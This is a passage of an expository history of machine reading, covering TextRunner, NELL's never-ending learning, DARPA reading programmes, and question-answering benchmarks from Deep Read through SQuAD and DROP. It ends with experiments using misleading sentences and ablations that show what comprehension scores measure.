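Suppose there are 2,000 cities and 2,000 possible errors, and that nine draws in ten give a city. Each city then has a probability c of 0.00045 per draw, and each error a probability e of 0.00005. If a name comes up twice in 10 draws, the probability that it is a city is 0.99, much as in the old formula. If it comes up twice in 10,000 draws, the probability is 0.60. In 50,000 draws it is about one in six million, because a real city should have come up more than 20 times by then. The full model lets some names be much more common than others, so it lowers the probability less for small towns.

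The model still treats sentences as independent draws, but they often aren't, because websites copy from one another. It also doesn't account for whether the writers were right, so it can assign very high confidence to a popular falsehood. TextRunner chose its relations from the text without anyone specifying them, but it did not get better at reading as it processed more pages.

### How NELL learned from its own output

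Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon wanted a program that would read better each day because of what it had read before. They started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, in January 2010, and it was still running in 2017. The group gave it an ontology (a list of categories, such as athlete, and relations, such as "athlete plays sport") and about a dozen labelled examples of each category and relation. NELL also had a stored copy of 500 million web pages, later 1.2 billion, and was allowed to make 100,000 Google searches a day. People could correct it through a website.

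NELL stores its facts as triples, which the group calls beliefs, each with a confidence and a record of where it came from. Several modules look at different evidence for the same belief. To decide whether Pittsburgh is a city, one module looks at spelling, since many names ending in "burgh" belong to cities. Another looks at the words around the name, such as "mayor of", in the stored pages. Others run live searches, check whether web pages list the name alongside known cities, or compare pictures.

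The program then repeats two operations. First, each module proposes beliefs to add or delete, and the Knowledge Integrator weighs the proposals and updates the knowledge base. Then NELL retrains the modules on the updated base. This cycle resembles expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating missing labels and refitting a model to the estimates. NELL can't run the full method, because its noun phrases could combine into some 10^17 possible relations, so it limits how many new beliefs each module can propose per category or relation in each round.

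A program that trains on its own output can easily go wrong, because its early mistakes become training examples. NELL's main protection was a set of constraints between its classifiers. Two modules that judge the same name from different evidence should agree. Other constraints link categories, so that every beverage is also a food and nothing is both a beverage and an emotion. The relation zooInCity has to join a zoo to a city, so doubt about whether a name refers to a zoo weakens any zooInCity belief that includes it. NELL also searched its knowledge base for rules, such as that an athlete who plays for a team probably plays that team's sport, and each rule it found became another constraint.

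NELL penalizes a belief that breaks a constraint but can still accept it, so one wrong belief doesn't automatically exclude a correct one. By 2017 NELL had more than 4,100 functions to learn, with over a million constraints between them. The constraints let NELL learn much more from a dozen examples than it could from the examples alone, because every known emotion is also an example of something that isn't a beverage.

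### What NELL had learned by 2017

By July 2017 NELL had completed 1,064 rounds and held about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them with high confidence. High confidence meant that one module had given the belief a score of at least 0.9 or that several modules had proposed it independently. About 97% of the 117 million, the figure people usually quote, were candidates still under consideration.

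To find out whether NELL's reading had improved, the group took its knowledge base from 12 points between round 166 and round 1,026. They trained NELL on each version and had it extract beliefs from the web for 31 predicates (18 categories and 13 relations). For each predicate, they took the 1,000 new beliefs with the highest confidence and sampled from different parts of the ranking. They left out anything that people had already corrected. Human judges then marked about 11,000 beliefs as right or wrong.

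The measure was mean average precision, which is higher when a system puts correct answers nearer the top of its list. If four answers in a list are right, wrong, right and right, the precision down to each right answer is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which averages 0.81. The group averaged such scores over the 31 predicates. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), the project's final report to DARPA, gives a rise from 0.30 to 0.55. That is a substantial improvement, though 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of NELL's beliefs were true.

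It is harder to tell how much of the gain NELL produced by itself. Training on old copies of the knowledge base is a good way to isolate the effect of what the system had gathered, but each later copy also reflected human corrections and modules that the group had added. In the first 802 rounds, people marked 85,088 beliefs as wrong. NELL started with about 9,000 examples, a dozen for each of 754 categories and relations, so the corrections outnumbered the initial examples by roughly nine to one. Project members made most of the corrections in the first two years, and outside visitors and Twitter followers later took over much of the work. The corrections were still very few compared with 117 million beliefs, and the rate of correction fell while accuracy rose.

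NELL's accuracy varied widely between predicates. For rivers and body parts, more than 95% of its 1,000 most confident beliefs were right. Fewer than half were right for machine learning authors, partly because the ontology had no similar category, such as authors on human-computer interaction, to provide counterexamples. There are few planets, so NELL also proposed wrong ones, such as "counter earth" and "asteroid ida".

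NELL correctly learned that "quarterback" and "first base" are positions in sports, but it also classified phrases ending in "layer", including "defence layer" and "cloud layer", as positions with high confidence. The spelling-based module probably contributed to this mistake. Once a few such phrases had entered the knowledge base, NELL would have retrained on them and accepted more. No constraint excluded them, so the error could grow without producing any conflict.

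Learning also became harder for NELL over time, because people write most often about the easiest facts. The emotions it learned early included "gladness" and "loneliness", and later ones included "cavilingness" and "incredible lightness". It found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred rounds. It then kept searching for at least a year without adding a useful one, because it could not detect that the category was full.

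NELL had trouble with facts that change over time. A triple such as PresidentOf(US, Trump) is true only for certain years, and Carnegie Mellon University calls dating such facts one of the most difficult problems in large-scale machine reading. A system that can't determine when a fact is true can hardly follow a story in which a man owns a wallet, loses it and gets it back. NELL also tended to accept whatever was repeated on the web, without checking how trustworthy the sources were. The group tried separate methods for the two problems and made some progress, but considered both unsolved in 2017.

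The knowledge was still useful for analysing individual sentences, and the group built a second program, micro-NELL, to do this using background facts. In "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots", the butterfly has the spots, but in "Mary caught the butterfly with the net", Mary has the net. Grammar allows both readings, so the program has to know something about butterflies and nets. The group's method for handling such phrases outperformed a leading parser. This result supports Lenat's claim that reading requires knowledge, but it doesn't show how much NELL's beliefs contributed, because the method also used other sources.

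### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

People can't check everything a program learns over years of running, so Mitchell's group looked for a way to estimate accuracy without labels, using how often NELL's classifiers agreed with one another.

Take three classifiers that answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names a city. Let their accuracies be a₁, a₂ and a₃, and suppose that their errors are independent. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate between the first two is

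g₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If we double this, subtract 1 and collect the terms, we get

2g₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

It helps to write dᵢ for 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a classifier that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the three pairs agree at rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. Then

d₁d₂ = 0.48, d₁d₃ = 0.32, d₂d₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so d₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If we assume that the classifiers do better than chance, d₁ must be 0.8. Then d₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. We can therefore calculate the accuracies, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, without checking any of the cities. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would fit the agreement rates equally well, but the assumption about chance rules them out.

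Correlated errors make these estimates wrong. With independent errors, the first two classifiers are both wrong 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. If they share a weakness, they might both be wrong 6% of the time, although their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8. They would then agree at a rate of 0.82 instead of 0.74, so d₁d₂ would appear to be 0.64. The same algebra would give accuracies of about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.67, overestimating the two classifiers that share mistakes and underestimating the third because it doesn't share them. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would agree every time and their estimated accuracies would all be 100%.

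NELL was exposed to this problem because its modules retrained on one shared knowledge base. Once "cloud layer" had entered as a sports position, every module could learn from the same wrong example. The group therefore replaced strict independence with the weaker assumption that more independent errors are more likely. On 15 of NELL's categories, the resulting estimates were within 0.01 of the true accuracies on average. That is a very good result, but 15 categories can't rule out larger errors elsewhere, and a program's own outputs still don't show whether its modules agree because they are right or because they share an error.

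### Government programmes

Government agencies began testing programs that extract facts from text at the Message Understanding Conferences, which ran from 1987 to 1998. At the fourth, in 1992, systems read news reports on terrorism in Latin America and filled in a form for each incident. Some reports described several incidents and others none, so the systems had to work out how many forms to fill in. The research institute SRI entered a program named FASTUS, which passed the text through a series of simple pattern matchers and merged the results. According to *SRI International FASTUS system MUC-6 test results and analysis*, the program's performance helped show that such methods could work on constrained tasks.

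Systems could therefore do well at these conferences without a detailed model of what had happened. The organisers chose the reports and decided which facts mattered. Filling in who attacked what was also a poor test of whether a program could work out why.

DARPA's Machine Reading Program, which began in 2009, had a much larger aim. *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) describes it as a plan for systems that read text and learn with little or no supervision, replacing both the expert and the engineer who encodes the expert's knowledge. In *The DARPA Machine Reading Program* (2010), Strassel, Adams and colleagues write that machines would learn to read from a few examples and then "read to learn what they need". Earlier research had mostly processed text for people to use, but this programme was meant to turn text into formal knowledge for other software.

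Three teams, led by IBM, SRI and the research company BBN, built reading systems. Defense Industry Daily's *Can DARPA Teach Machines to Read?* reports contracts of $23.7 million for IBM and $29.7 million for BBN, and another $13 million for the company SAIC to run the evaluation over five years. The evaluators chose and annotated texts, built reasoning programs for the reading systems to work with, and wrote questions with known answers. DARPA also planned to test the systems on subjects it had not revealed to the teams, so that they could not tune a system to one subject as developers could for terrorism reports.

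*Machine Reading*, a description by UTCS Artificial Intelligence at the University of Texas, states that the goal was to complete a task that needed knowledge from text, not to capture everything the text contained. This makes scoring practical, since nobody has to list every fact in a document. But learning a fact that no question requires doesn't improve a system's score, so even complete success would have told us little about whether the system could acquire knowledge unprompted.

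DARPA's plans for 2011 and 2012 included reasoning about space, time and events, but set no target scores. One system, built by Freedman and colleagues at BBN, learned relations from a handful of examples, as DARPA's programme intended. It was a useful start, but it missed well over half of what was in the texts and was far from replacing an expert.

The programme was meant to run for five years but "lasted only 3", according to a talk abstract by David Israel, who led SRI's team (Israel (2015), in *Machine Reading*). DARPA had planned to spend $29.9 million on it in the 2012 budget year. A year later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) put that figure at $24.4 million, with nothing for 2013. The document attributes part of the fall in the wider machine-intelligence budget to the end of machine reading, but neither it nor Israel explains why DARPA ended the programme.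 Poor results, a change of priorities or pressure on the budget could each account for the early end, so it doesn't prove that the systems had failed.

The next programme, Deep Exploration and Filtering of Text (DEFT), does suggest a change of priorities. DARPA announced it in May 2012. Gianchandani (2012) reports in *DARPA to Unveil Initiative on Natural Language Analysis* that it was meant to help military staff plan and make decisions, so people were again the intended users. DEFT also funded NELL's development from late 2012 to 2017.

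In 2014, DARPA launched Big Mechanism, a more specialised machine-reading project. Its software read research papers on cancers that involve the Ras family of genes and extracted statements about how proteins interact, such as one protein activating another. Other software assembled these statements into causal models that could help explain experimental results. This came closer to modelling than NELL's triples did, because a causal model can be used to predict how blocking one protein with a drug would affect the rest of a cell.

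Researchers at Harvard Medical School developed INDRA, one of the programs that assembled the statements. Its simplest measure of confidence makes a useful correction to the idea that repetition removes error. For one reading program, it takes the probability that a statement is wrong after n supporting sentences to be

s + rⁿ

where r is the rate of random errors and s the rate of systematic ones. With r = 0.3 and s = 0.05, the probability of error falls from 0.35 after one sentence to 0.14 after two, but it never falls below 0.05. If a program always confuses two proteins with similar names, a hundred more papers won't help. A second reading program might, provided that it doesn't make the same mistake. People still decided that the programs should read about cancer, and which mechanisms were worth explaining.

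### How much the systems decided for themselves

These systems did much of their work without help. TextRunner turned sentences into triples without anyone selecting the sentences, and NELL ran day and night for years, adding and deleting beliefs that no person had looked at. The systems also kept what they found, so they met the requirement of unprompted acquisition that knowledge be lasting.

The systems depended much more on people to decide what was worth learning. NELL could propose new relations by looking for phrases that often connected two of its categories, but a person filtered the proposals before NELL could use them. Of the proposed relations, 62 entered its ontology. For one of them, which linked clothes that go together, NELL gathered thousands of examples, including a tuxedo jacket and a tie. That is probably the nearest any of these systems came to finding a subject by itself.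 A later method proposed 86,000 relations, more than NELL's hardware and software could handle, and the NELL group considered asking its Twitter followers which were interesting.

The group also decided when to give NELL harder tasks. For the first six months it only sorted names into categories and pairs of names into relations, and the researchers added the search for rules and new relations later. Learning never changed some parts of the program, including its method of finding noun phrases. With DARPA's support, the group also enabled NELL to search the web when its knowledge base couldn't answer a query. Carnegie Mellon University counts this among the most successful extensions, although it made NELL more responsive to requests without making it less dependent on them.

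NELL did not direct its reading towards subjects on which it had little information. It could keep a low-confidence belief for months without looking for pages that might confirm or refute it. In 2017 the group was planning a component that would estimate where NELL most needed to improve and direct its learning there.

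## Question-answering tests on short passages and school exams

Mitchell's group had people mark about 11,000 of NELL's beliefs to find out whether its reading had improved. It takes less work to test reading as schools do, by giving a child a passage and some questions and marking the answers against a key. Researchers have built tests like this for machines since the 1990s, because each test gives a single score that they can compare across systems and with people. The tests mainly measure reading, though a few call for some modelling.

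Nearly all of these scores date from 1999 to 2021, so a low score is not evidence of a limit in current language models. The scores are useful for understanding how researchers measured reading ability as a number and what people took that number to mean.

### A school worksheet

In 1999 a team at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, bought remedial reading sheets for children in grades 3 to 6, roughly ages eight to twelve. Each sheet had a story in the style of a news report, followed by questions starting with who, what, when, where and why. The publisher had written the questions and the answer key. *Deep Read*, by Hirschman, Light and colleagues, describes a program they developed on about 60 of these stories and tested on another 60.

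The program answered with a whole sentence from the story. It treated the question and each sentence as unordered sets of words and chose the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The question "Who gave books to the new library?" shares only the word "books" with the sentence "By giving it 6,457 of his books, Thomas Jefferson helped get it started." Reducing verbs to their basic form adds a match between "gave" and "giving". Since the answer to a "who" question should be a person, software that recognises Thomas Jefferson as a person's name adds a third match.

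Simple overlap found an acceptable sentence for 28% of the 300 test questions, compared with 4–5% for a random choice. The automatic refinements raised this to 33%, and having people mark the names and pronouns by hand raised it to 36%. "Why" questions were the hardest, at around 20%. A program that answered in whole sentences could have scored at most 89%, because the annotator found no sentence that properly answered the other 11% of the questions.

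One attraction of school tests was that scores for children already existed, but Hirschman and colleagues don't report any for these sheets, so there is no date on which a machine outscored people on this test. Hirschman's team believed that with more knowledge of language and the world, their system could "quickly" reach primary-school level, and could move on to practical uses within a few years. Fourteen years later, researchers at Microsoft still considered stories for seven-year-olds too hard for any computer.

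### Stories written for the test

For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) at Microsoft paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write 660 short stories for young children. Each worker added four multiple-choice questions with four options each. Software flagged any word outside a list of about 8,000 that a seven-year-old is likely to know. The stories were fiction, so a program couldn't find the answers in an encyclopedia. In one, James the Turtle eats two jars of pudding in a grocery store, orders 15 bags of fries at a restaurant, and heads home without paying.

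Workers had to mark at least two of their four questions as needing more than one sentence of the story to answer. Richardson and colleagues hoped this would defeat programs that only match words. On the first 160 stories, a word-matching program got 76% of the single-sentence test questions right and 58% of those needing more than one sentence. On the later set of 500 stories, the figures were 57% and 56%, so the requirement hardly mattered. Overall, the program scored 66% on the small set and 57% on the large one, compared with 25% for guessing. A program that judged whether each possible answer followed from the story did worse than word matching on both sets.

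Online workers who rated the stories scored between 95.3% and 97.7% on the questions, depending on the set and how much it had been edited. Richardson and colleagues excluded the 4% of raters who got fewer than 80% of the answers right. On the large set, they also inspected questions that many raters had missed and repaired most of them. The human baseline is reasonable evidence that the questions have answers, but because of these steps it is higher than a random sample of people would have scored on the first draft.

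By 2016 the best machine scores were 75% on the small set and 71% on the large one, according to the project's results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*. Machines were still more than 20 points behind people, and the page lists no later scores. Researchers were by then turning to neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples, but MCTest had only 370 training stories.

### A million questions from news summaries

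In 2015, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford found a way to produce questions without paying anyone to write them. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* used articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites, which summarised each article in a few bullet points. The researchers removed one name from a bullet point and had the machine supply it from the article. A story about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson produced the question "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." The method produced more than a million of these fill-in-the-blank questions, which educators call cloze tests.

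A program could answer some of the questions without reading the article. For example, a program trained on other Daily Mail articles could fill in "cancer" in "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues replaced every name with a code, so that "Clarkson" became "ent212", and shuffled the codes each time the program saw the article.

One of their programs, the Attentive Reader, used a method called attention. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, give a simpler version of it. The network turns the question into a vector q, and turns each word of the article, together with its surroundings, into a vector pᵢ. It then gives each word a weight

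αᵢ = exp(qᵀWpᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵀWpⱼ)

where W is a table of numbers that the network learns in training. The weights add up to 1, and words that seem relevant to the question get more of the total. The network adds up the word vectors in these proportions, o = Σ αᵢpᵢ, and chooses the name that best fits o. Nothing in this procedure needs a record of who did what, although the vectors could contain some of that information.

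The Attentive Reader chose the right name for 63.0% of the CNN questions and 69.0% of the Daily Mail ones. Always picking the name that appears most often in the article would have scored about 30% and 26%. Chen and colleagues' version reached 73.6% and 76.6%. They also built a classifier from simple clues, such as how often a name appears and whether the words next to it match the question. It scored 67.9% on CNN, better than any of DeepMind's networks.

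The test came without a standard measure of how well people would do on it. Its codes sometimes made questions impossible even for people, because the software that inserted them could mistake one person for another. Chen and colleagues thought machines had little prospect of getting the last 20% of the questions right, mostly because of problems like this. By late 2016, about 18 months after the test's release, the best scores were close to that limit. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) lists one system that scored 77.4% on CNN and 78.1% on the Daily Mail. Researchers later used the same articles and bullet points mainly to train programs that write summaries.

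### SQuAD and its two scores

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, contained questions written by people and was large enough to suit neural networks. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid online workers to write up to five questions on each paragraph, which produced 107,785 questions. The workers highlighted the answer in the paragraph, so every answer is a span, or unbroken stretch of text. The researchers urged them to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph. One question, on a paragraph about rain and snow, is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The answer is "gravity", taken from the phrase "falls under gravity".

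Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one in the key. F1 gives partial credit for words an answer shares with one in the key. Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Suppose that the answer in the key is "in the late 1990s" and the system gives "late 1990s". The answers aren't identical, so exact match is 0. For F1, dropping "the" leaves three words in the key: "in", "late" and "1990s". Both of the system's words are among them, so precision P is 2/2 = 1. The system gave two of the three words in the key, so recall R is 2/3. F1 combines the two:

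F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

Each test question has at least three human answers, and a system's score comes from the one it matches best. If another worker had highlighted only "late 1990s", the same response would have scored 1 on both measures.

The first system, a statistical model with 180 million features, scored 40.4% on exact match and 51.0% on F1. It chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of its errors came from misplacing the start or end of the answer.

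To obtain a human baseline, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers. These second answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from unimportant words rather than misread questions. For example, one worker highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1, although both workers had probably understood the paragraph in the same way.

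The human score on SQuAD also depended on who measured it and how. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.304% for exact match and 91.221% for F1 on a revised version of the dataset. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, used another method and measured human F1 on SQuAD at only 80.7%. The best published system in late 2016 had an F1 of 77.8%, about three points below the *NewsQA* figure and more than 13 below the revised official one.

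SQuAD required little modelling. In a sample of 192 questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 13.6% needed information from more than one sentence and 9.1% needed world knowledge to connect the question to the text. Most of the difficulty came from differences in wording or sentence structure between the question and the text. Of Marcus and Davis's five questions about the lost wallet, "Who almost lost $1,500?" would fit the format, since a reader can highlight "Mr. Thompson" in the passage. The question of why he slapped his pocket would not fit, because Wilder doesn't state the reason.

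### The claims of January 2018

In January 2018 Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba both announced that they had matched or beaten people on SQuAD. Their systems were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained networks. The leaderboard showed these results:

| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| Alibaba | 82.440 | 88.607 |
| Human baseline | 82.304 | 91.221 |

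Both systems passed the human baseline on exact match but remained more than two and a half points below it on F1. On the test set of 9,533 questions, Microsoft's lead on exact match amounts to about 33 questions and Alibaba's to about 13. Exact match also penalises people more than F1 does for highlighting a word too many. A system trained on 87,599 examples can learn where the workers usually stopped highlighting, whereas a person doing the task for the first time has to guess.

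The comparison also favoured the machines because a machine's answer could match any of at least three answers to the question, whereas the person's could match any of the other answers, normally at least two. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), two of whom had helped create the dataset, wrote later that year in *Know What You Don't Know* that the baseline was based on one person and probably underestimated human performance. The margins were 13 and 33 questions, so a slightly fairer baseline might well have reversed the result.

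The machines had learned to highlight answers in Wikipedia paragraphs, and workers had written each question so that its answer was in the paragraph. The result was still impressive, because less than two years earlier the first system had scored 40.4% on the same test. But Newsweek claimed much more, announcing in a headline that robots could now read better than humans and that this put millions of jobs at risk. Alibaba had encouraged this by presenting its score as the first time a machine had outdone people in reading comprehension.

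In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, Marcus and Davis predicted that neither company's system would come close to handling the wallet scene. They don't report trying either system on it. By October 2018, Google's language model BERT had reached an F1 of 93.2% on SQuAD, and machines were then ahead of humans on both measures.

### Questions with no answer, and questions with several steps

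In the original SQuAD every question had an answer in the paragraph, so a system could succeed by choosing the likeliest span without checking that it was right. To remove this advantage, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had workers write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs didn't answer, each with something in the paragraph that looked like an answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It doesn't name the treaty, but a careless reader asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" might choose the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

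SQuAD 2.0 mixed these new questions with the old ones. Systems had to decline to answer the unanswerable questions, and got full marks for each one they declined. One type of system had an F1 score of 85.8% on the old test and 66.3% on the new one when trained on SQuAD 2.0. Declining every question would have scored 48.9%, the share of questions that were unanswerable. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave the worker's decoy answer about half the time, and so did people.

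Rajpurkar and colleagues also measured the human baseline of 89.5% more carefully, collecting an average of 4.8 answers per question and taking the majority choice. People's exact-match score rose to 86.9%, from 82.3% on the old test. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from voting, because the questions with no answer may also have raised the score. A reader who correctly leaves a question blank can't miss an exact match by highlighting an extra word. In a sample of 100 questions that were supposed to have no answer, 7 did have one.

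Machines took less than a year to catch up. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) describes a 2019 system that reached 83% with the help of extra unanswerable questions generated by another program. In March 2019 a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK scored 89.47%, against a human score of 89.45%. It was again an ensemble, but this time it also beat the human score on exact match.

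Other researchers tried to collect questions that took more steps to answer. For HotpotQA (2018), workers saw pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions that needed both. A reader might have to find out which band recorded a song before looking up where the band came from. The workers also marked the sentences that supported the answer. In the easier version, a system gets the two right paragraphs mixed with eight others. The first system had an F1 of 59% on that version, while people scored about 91%. Later systems on the leaderboard reached the mid-80s but never clearly passed people.

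DROP (2019) tests counting, sorting and arithmetic over a paragraph. A report on an American football game may list the distances of several field goals, and the question may ask how many yards longer the longest was than the shortest. The answer is often a number that does not appear in the text. Workers tried their questions on an existing reading system as they wrote and had to find ones it got wrong, which lowered the first scores. The best existing system had an F1 of 33%, against about 96% for experts.

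Answering a DROP question about a game is somewhat closer to modelling than highlighting "gravity" is, because the system has to pick out several events and compare them. But it can answer the field-goal question from a list of distances, without understanding who was winning or why a team chose to kick.

### Exams and a quiz show

A second way to test machines is to give them an exam that people already take. The machine usually gets no passage, so it must already have the knowledge it needs, and the result depends heavily on how it acquired that knowledge.

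Project Halo, in 2003, is the clearest example of machines earning exam scores without reading. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to prepare systems for questions from Advanced Placement chemistry, a college-level course for American school students. One team was from Cycorp, the company behind Cyc. The teams had a few months to encode about 70 pages of a textbook in formal logic, and they then translated the exam questions into logic too. All three systems did about as well as the median student, and they could explain their answers.

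The machines had therefore read neither the book nor the exam. The systems could reason well about chemistry once people had written it in the right form, which fits Lenat's view that hand-built knowledge is useful. But writing it that way cost about $10,000 a page, or some $700,000 for the 70 pages. Halo left out the part of Reddy's challenge that required a machine to read the textbook chapter itself.

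In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat the two most successful human champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy!, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. IBM had stored about 200 million pages of ordinary text in the machine beforehand, including encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles, and Watson had no internet connection during the game. It received the clues as electronic text and didn't hear or see them.

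Watson analysed the wording of a clue, searched its collection, and listed many possible answers. Separate programs scored the evidence for each, and Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the best answer was high enough. It still made mistakes, such as answering Toronto instead of Chicago to a clue about airports in the category "U.S. Cities." Rajpurkar and colleagues note that many of Watson's methods came from annual contests in finding answers in large document collections, and that such methods often rely on the same answer appearing in several documents, while a SQuAD system gets only one paragraph. Watson's win was therefore largely an achievement of macro-reading.

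The best-known school exam result came from Aristo, a system at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Allen founded in 2014 with Etzioni as its first head. In a 2016 contest on eighth-grade science questions, the best system got 59% right. In 2019 Aristo scored over 90% on questions from New York State's eighth-grade science exam, which students take at about 13 or 14, and over 83% on twelfth-grade questions.

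Those percentages cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, so 90% isn't the mark Aristo would have received for the whole exam. Aristo's researchers disclosed that they had left out the other questions, but news reports that a machine had passed the test made this easy to miss.

One exam question asked whether a magnet, filter paper, a balance or a voltmeter would best separate iron filings from black pepper. Few texts are likely to mention that mixture. A system can still work out the answer if it has learned that magnets attract iron but not pepper, or it can choose "magnet" because the word often appears near "iron". Aristo combined several solvers, some of which searched a large collection of text, but most of its improvement came from language models such as BERT. Much of its knowledge was therefore stored in the models' parameters. The models had learned it from ordinary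 text, so nobody had to encode it page by page as Halo's teams had, but people still chose the text and trained the models on earlier exam questions.

### What became of the tests

| Test | First machine score | Human baseline | When machines passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Read, 1999 | 28–36% | None reported | No date possible |
| MCTest, 2013 | 57–66% | 95–98% | Not by 2016, when its results page ends |
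| CNN/Daily Mail, 2015 | 63% and 69% (Attentive Reader) | No standard figure | No date possible |
| SQuAD, 2016 | 40.4% exact match, 51.0% F1 | 82.3% and 91.2% (revised) | January 2018 on exact match, by October 2018 on F1 |
| SQuAD 2.0, 2018 | 66.3% F1 | 89.5% | March 2019 |
| HotpotQA, 2018 | 59% F1 (easier version) | About 91% | No clear date |
| DROP, 2019 | 33% F1 | About 96% | No clear date |

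SQuAD stopped being useful for comparing the best systems soon after machines passed the human baselines. By 2021 the top entry on SQuAD 2.0 had an F1 of 93.2%, almost four points above the human baseline, and developers of large language models were moving to broader and harder exams. Changes in technology also made SQuAD less useful. SQuAD systems were usually networks that engineers had trained on the test's own examples, but a general language model answers in its own words and may lose marks for giving a full sentence when the answer key has only two words.

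Some of the tests were still in use in 2025. In January, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported an F1 of 92.2% on DROP for its R1 model, up from 33% for the first systems but below the expert baseline. In March, Google published results for its Gemma 3 models on DROP and on ARC, a set of school science questions from the Aristo project. Researchers also used HotpotQA that year to train and test models that search for information before answering.

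These newer scores may come partly from contamination, since the questions and many of the answers have been on the web for years.

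## Experiments on what a comprehension score shows

A program that answers "gravity" to a question about falling rain gets the same mark whether it understood the paragraph or picked a noun near the right words. To tell the two apart, researchers change one thing about a test and run it again, or measure what happens inside a network as it processes the text.

### A misleading sentence

A sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it should fool a program that only matches words. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added such sentences to SQuAD, the test in which a system highlights its answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. In one paragraph, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading system correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added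 "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the system answered Jeff Dean.

A program drafted these sentences from the questions. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced some words with related words or opposites, changing "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then combined the altered question with "Central Park", a stock false answer of roughly the right type, to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that actually answered the original question.

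Across sixteen published systems and 1,000 questions, the average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In this harsher version of the test, Jia and Liang tried up to five approved sentences on each system and kept whichever lowered its score the most. With one approved sentence chosen at random, the systems averaged 46.6%, a fall of about 29 points. People's scores fell only 3.4 points on the random version, from 92.6% to 89.2%.

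People match words too, but the added sentences don't seem to have caused most of their mistakes. On the harsh version, only 27.3% of people's new wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four systems Jia and Liang studied most closely. Those systems tended to keep answering correctly when a phrase from the question appeared word for word in the original paragraph, as one would expect if they relied on matching.

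Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with misleading sentences in them. Its score on the harsh version rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, but it scored only 39.2% when they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of false answers. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the specific false answers used in training, such as "Central Park".

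Later models did better on these paragraphs. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports its best scores for a version of Google's BERT, and attributes them largely to BERT's higher score on ordinary SQuAD rather than to greater resistance to the trick.

Distracting text still lowered accuracy in 2026. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) measured how a language model's answers changed when misleading documents were added to the ones it had retrieved. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 35.09% to 22.81% with conflicting documents and to 24.56% with adversarial ones. These percentages match 20, 13 and 14 right answers out of 57, so the sample may have been tiny. The starting score of 35% is also low, and the strongest current models may behave differently. A doctor faced with contradictory documents would also have a reason to hesitate, whereas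 Jia and Liang's added sentences never contradicted the right answer.

### Taking away the question or the passage

If a system can answer without the passage, its score doesn't measure how well it read the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained networks on altered versions of five tests, in two conditions. One paired the passages with random questions. The other kept the questions but replaced each passage with gibberish that still contained the possible answers.

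| Test | Both intact | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |
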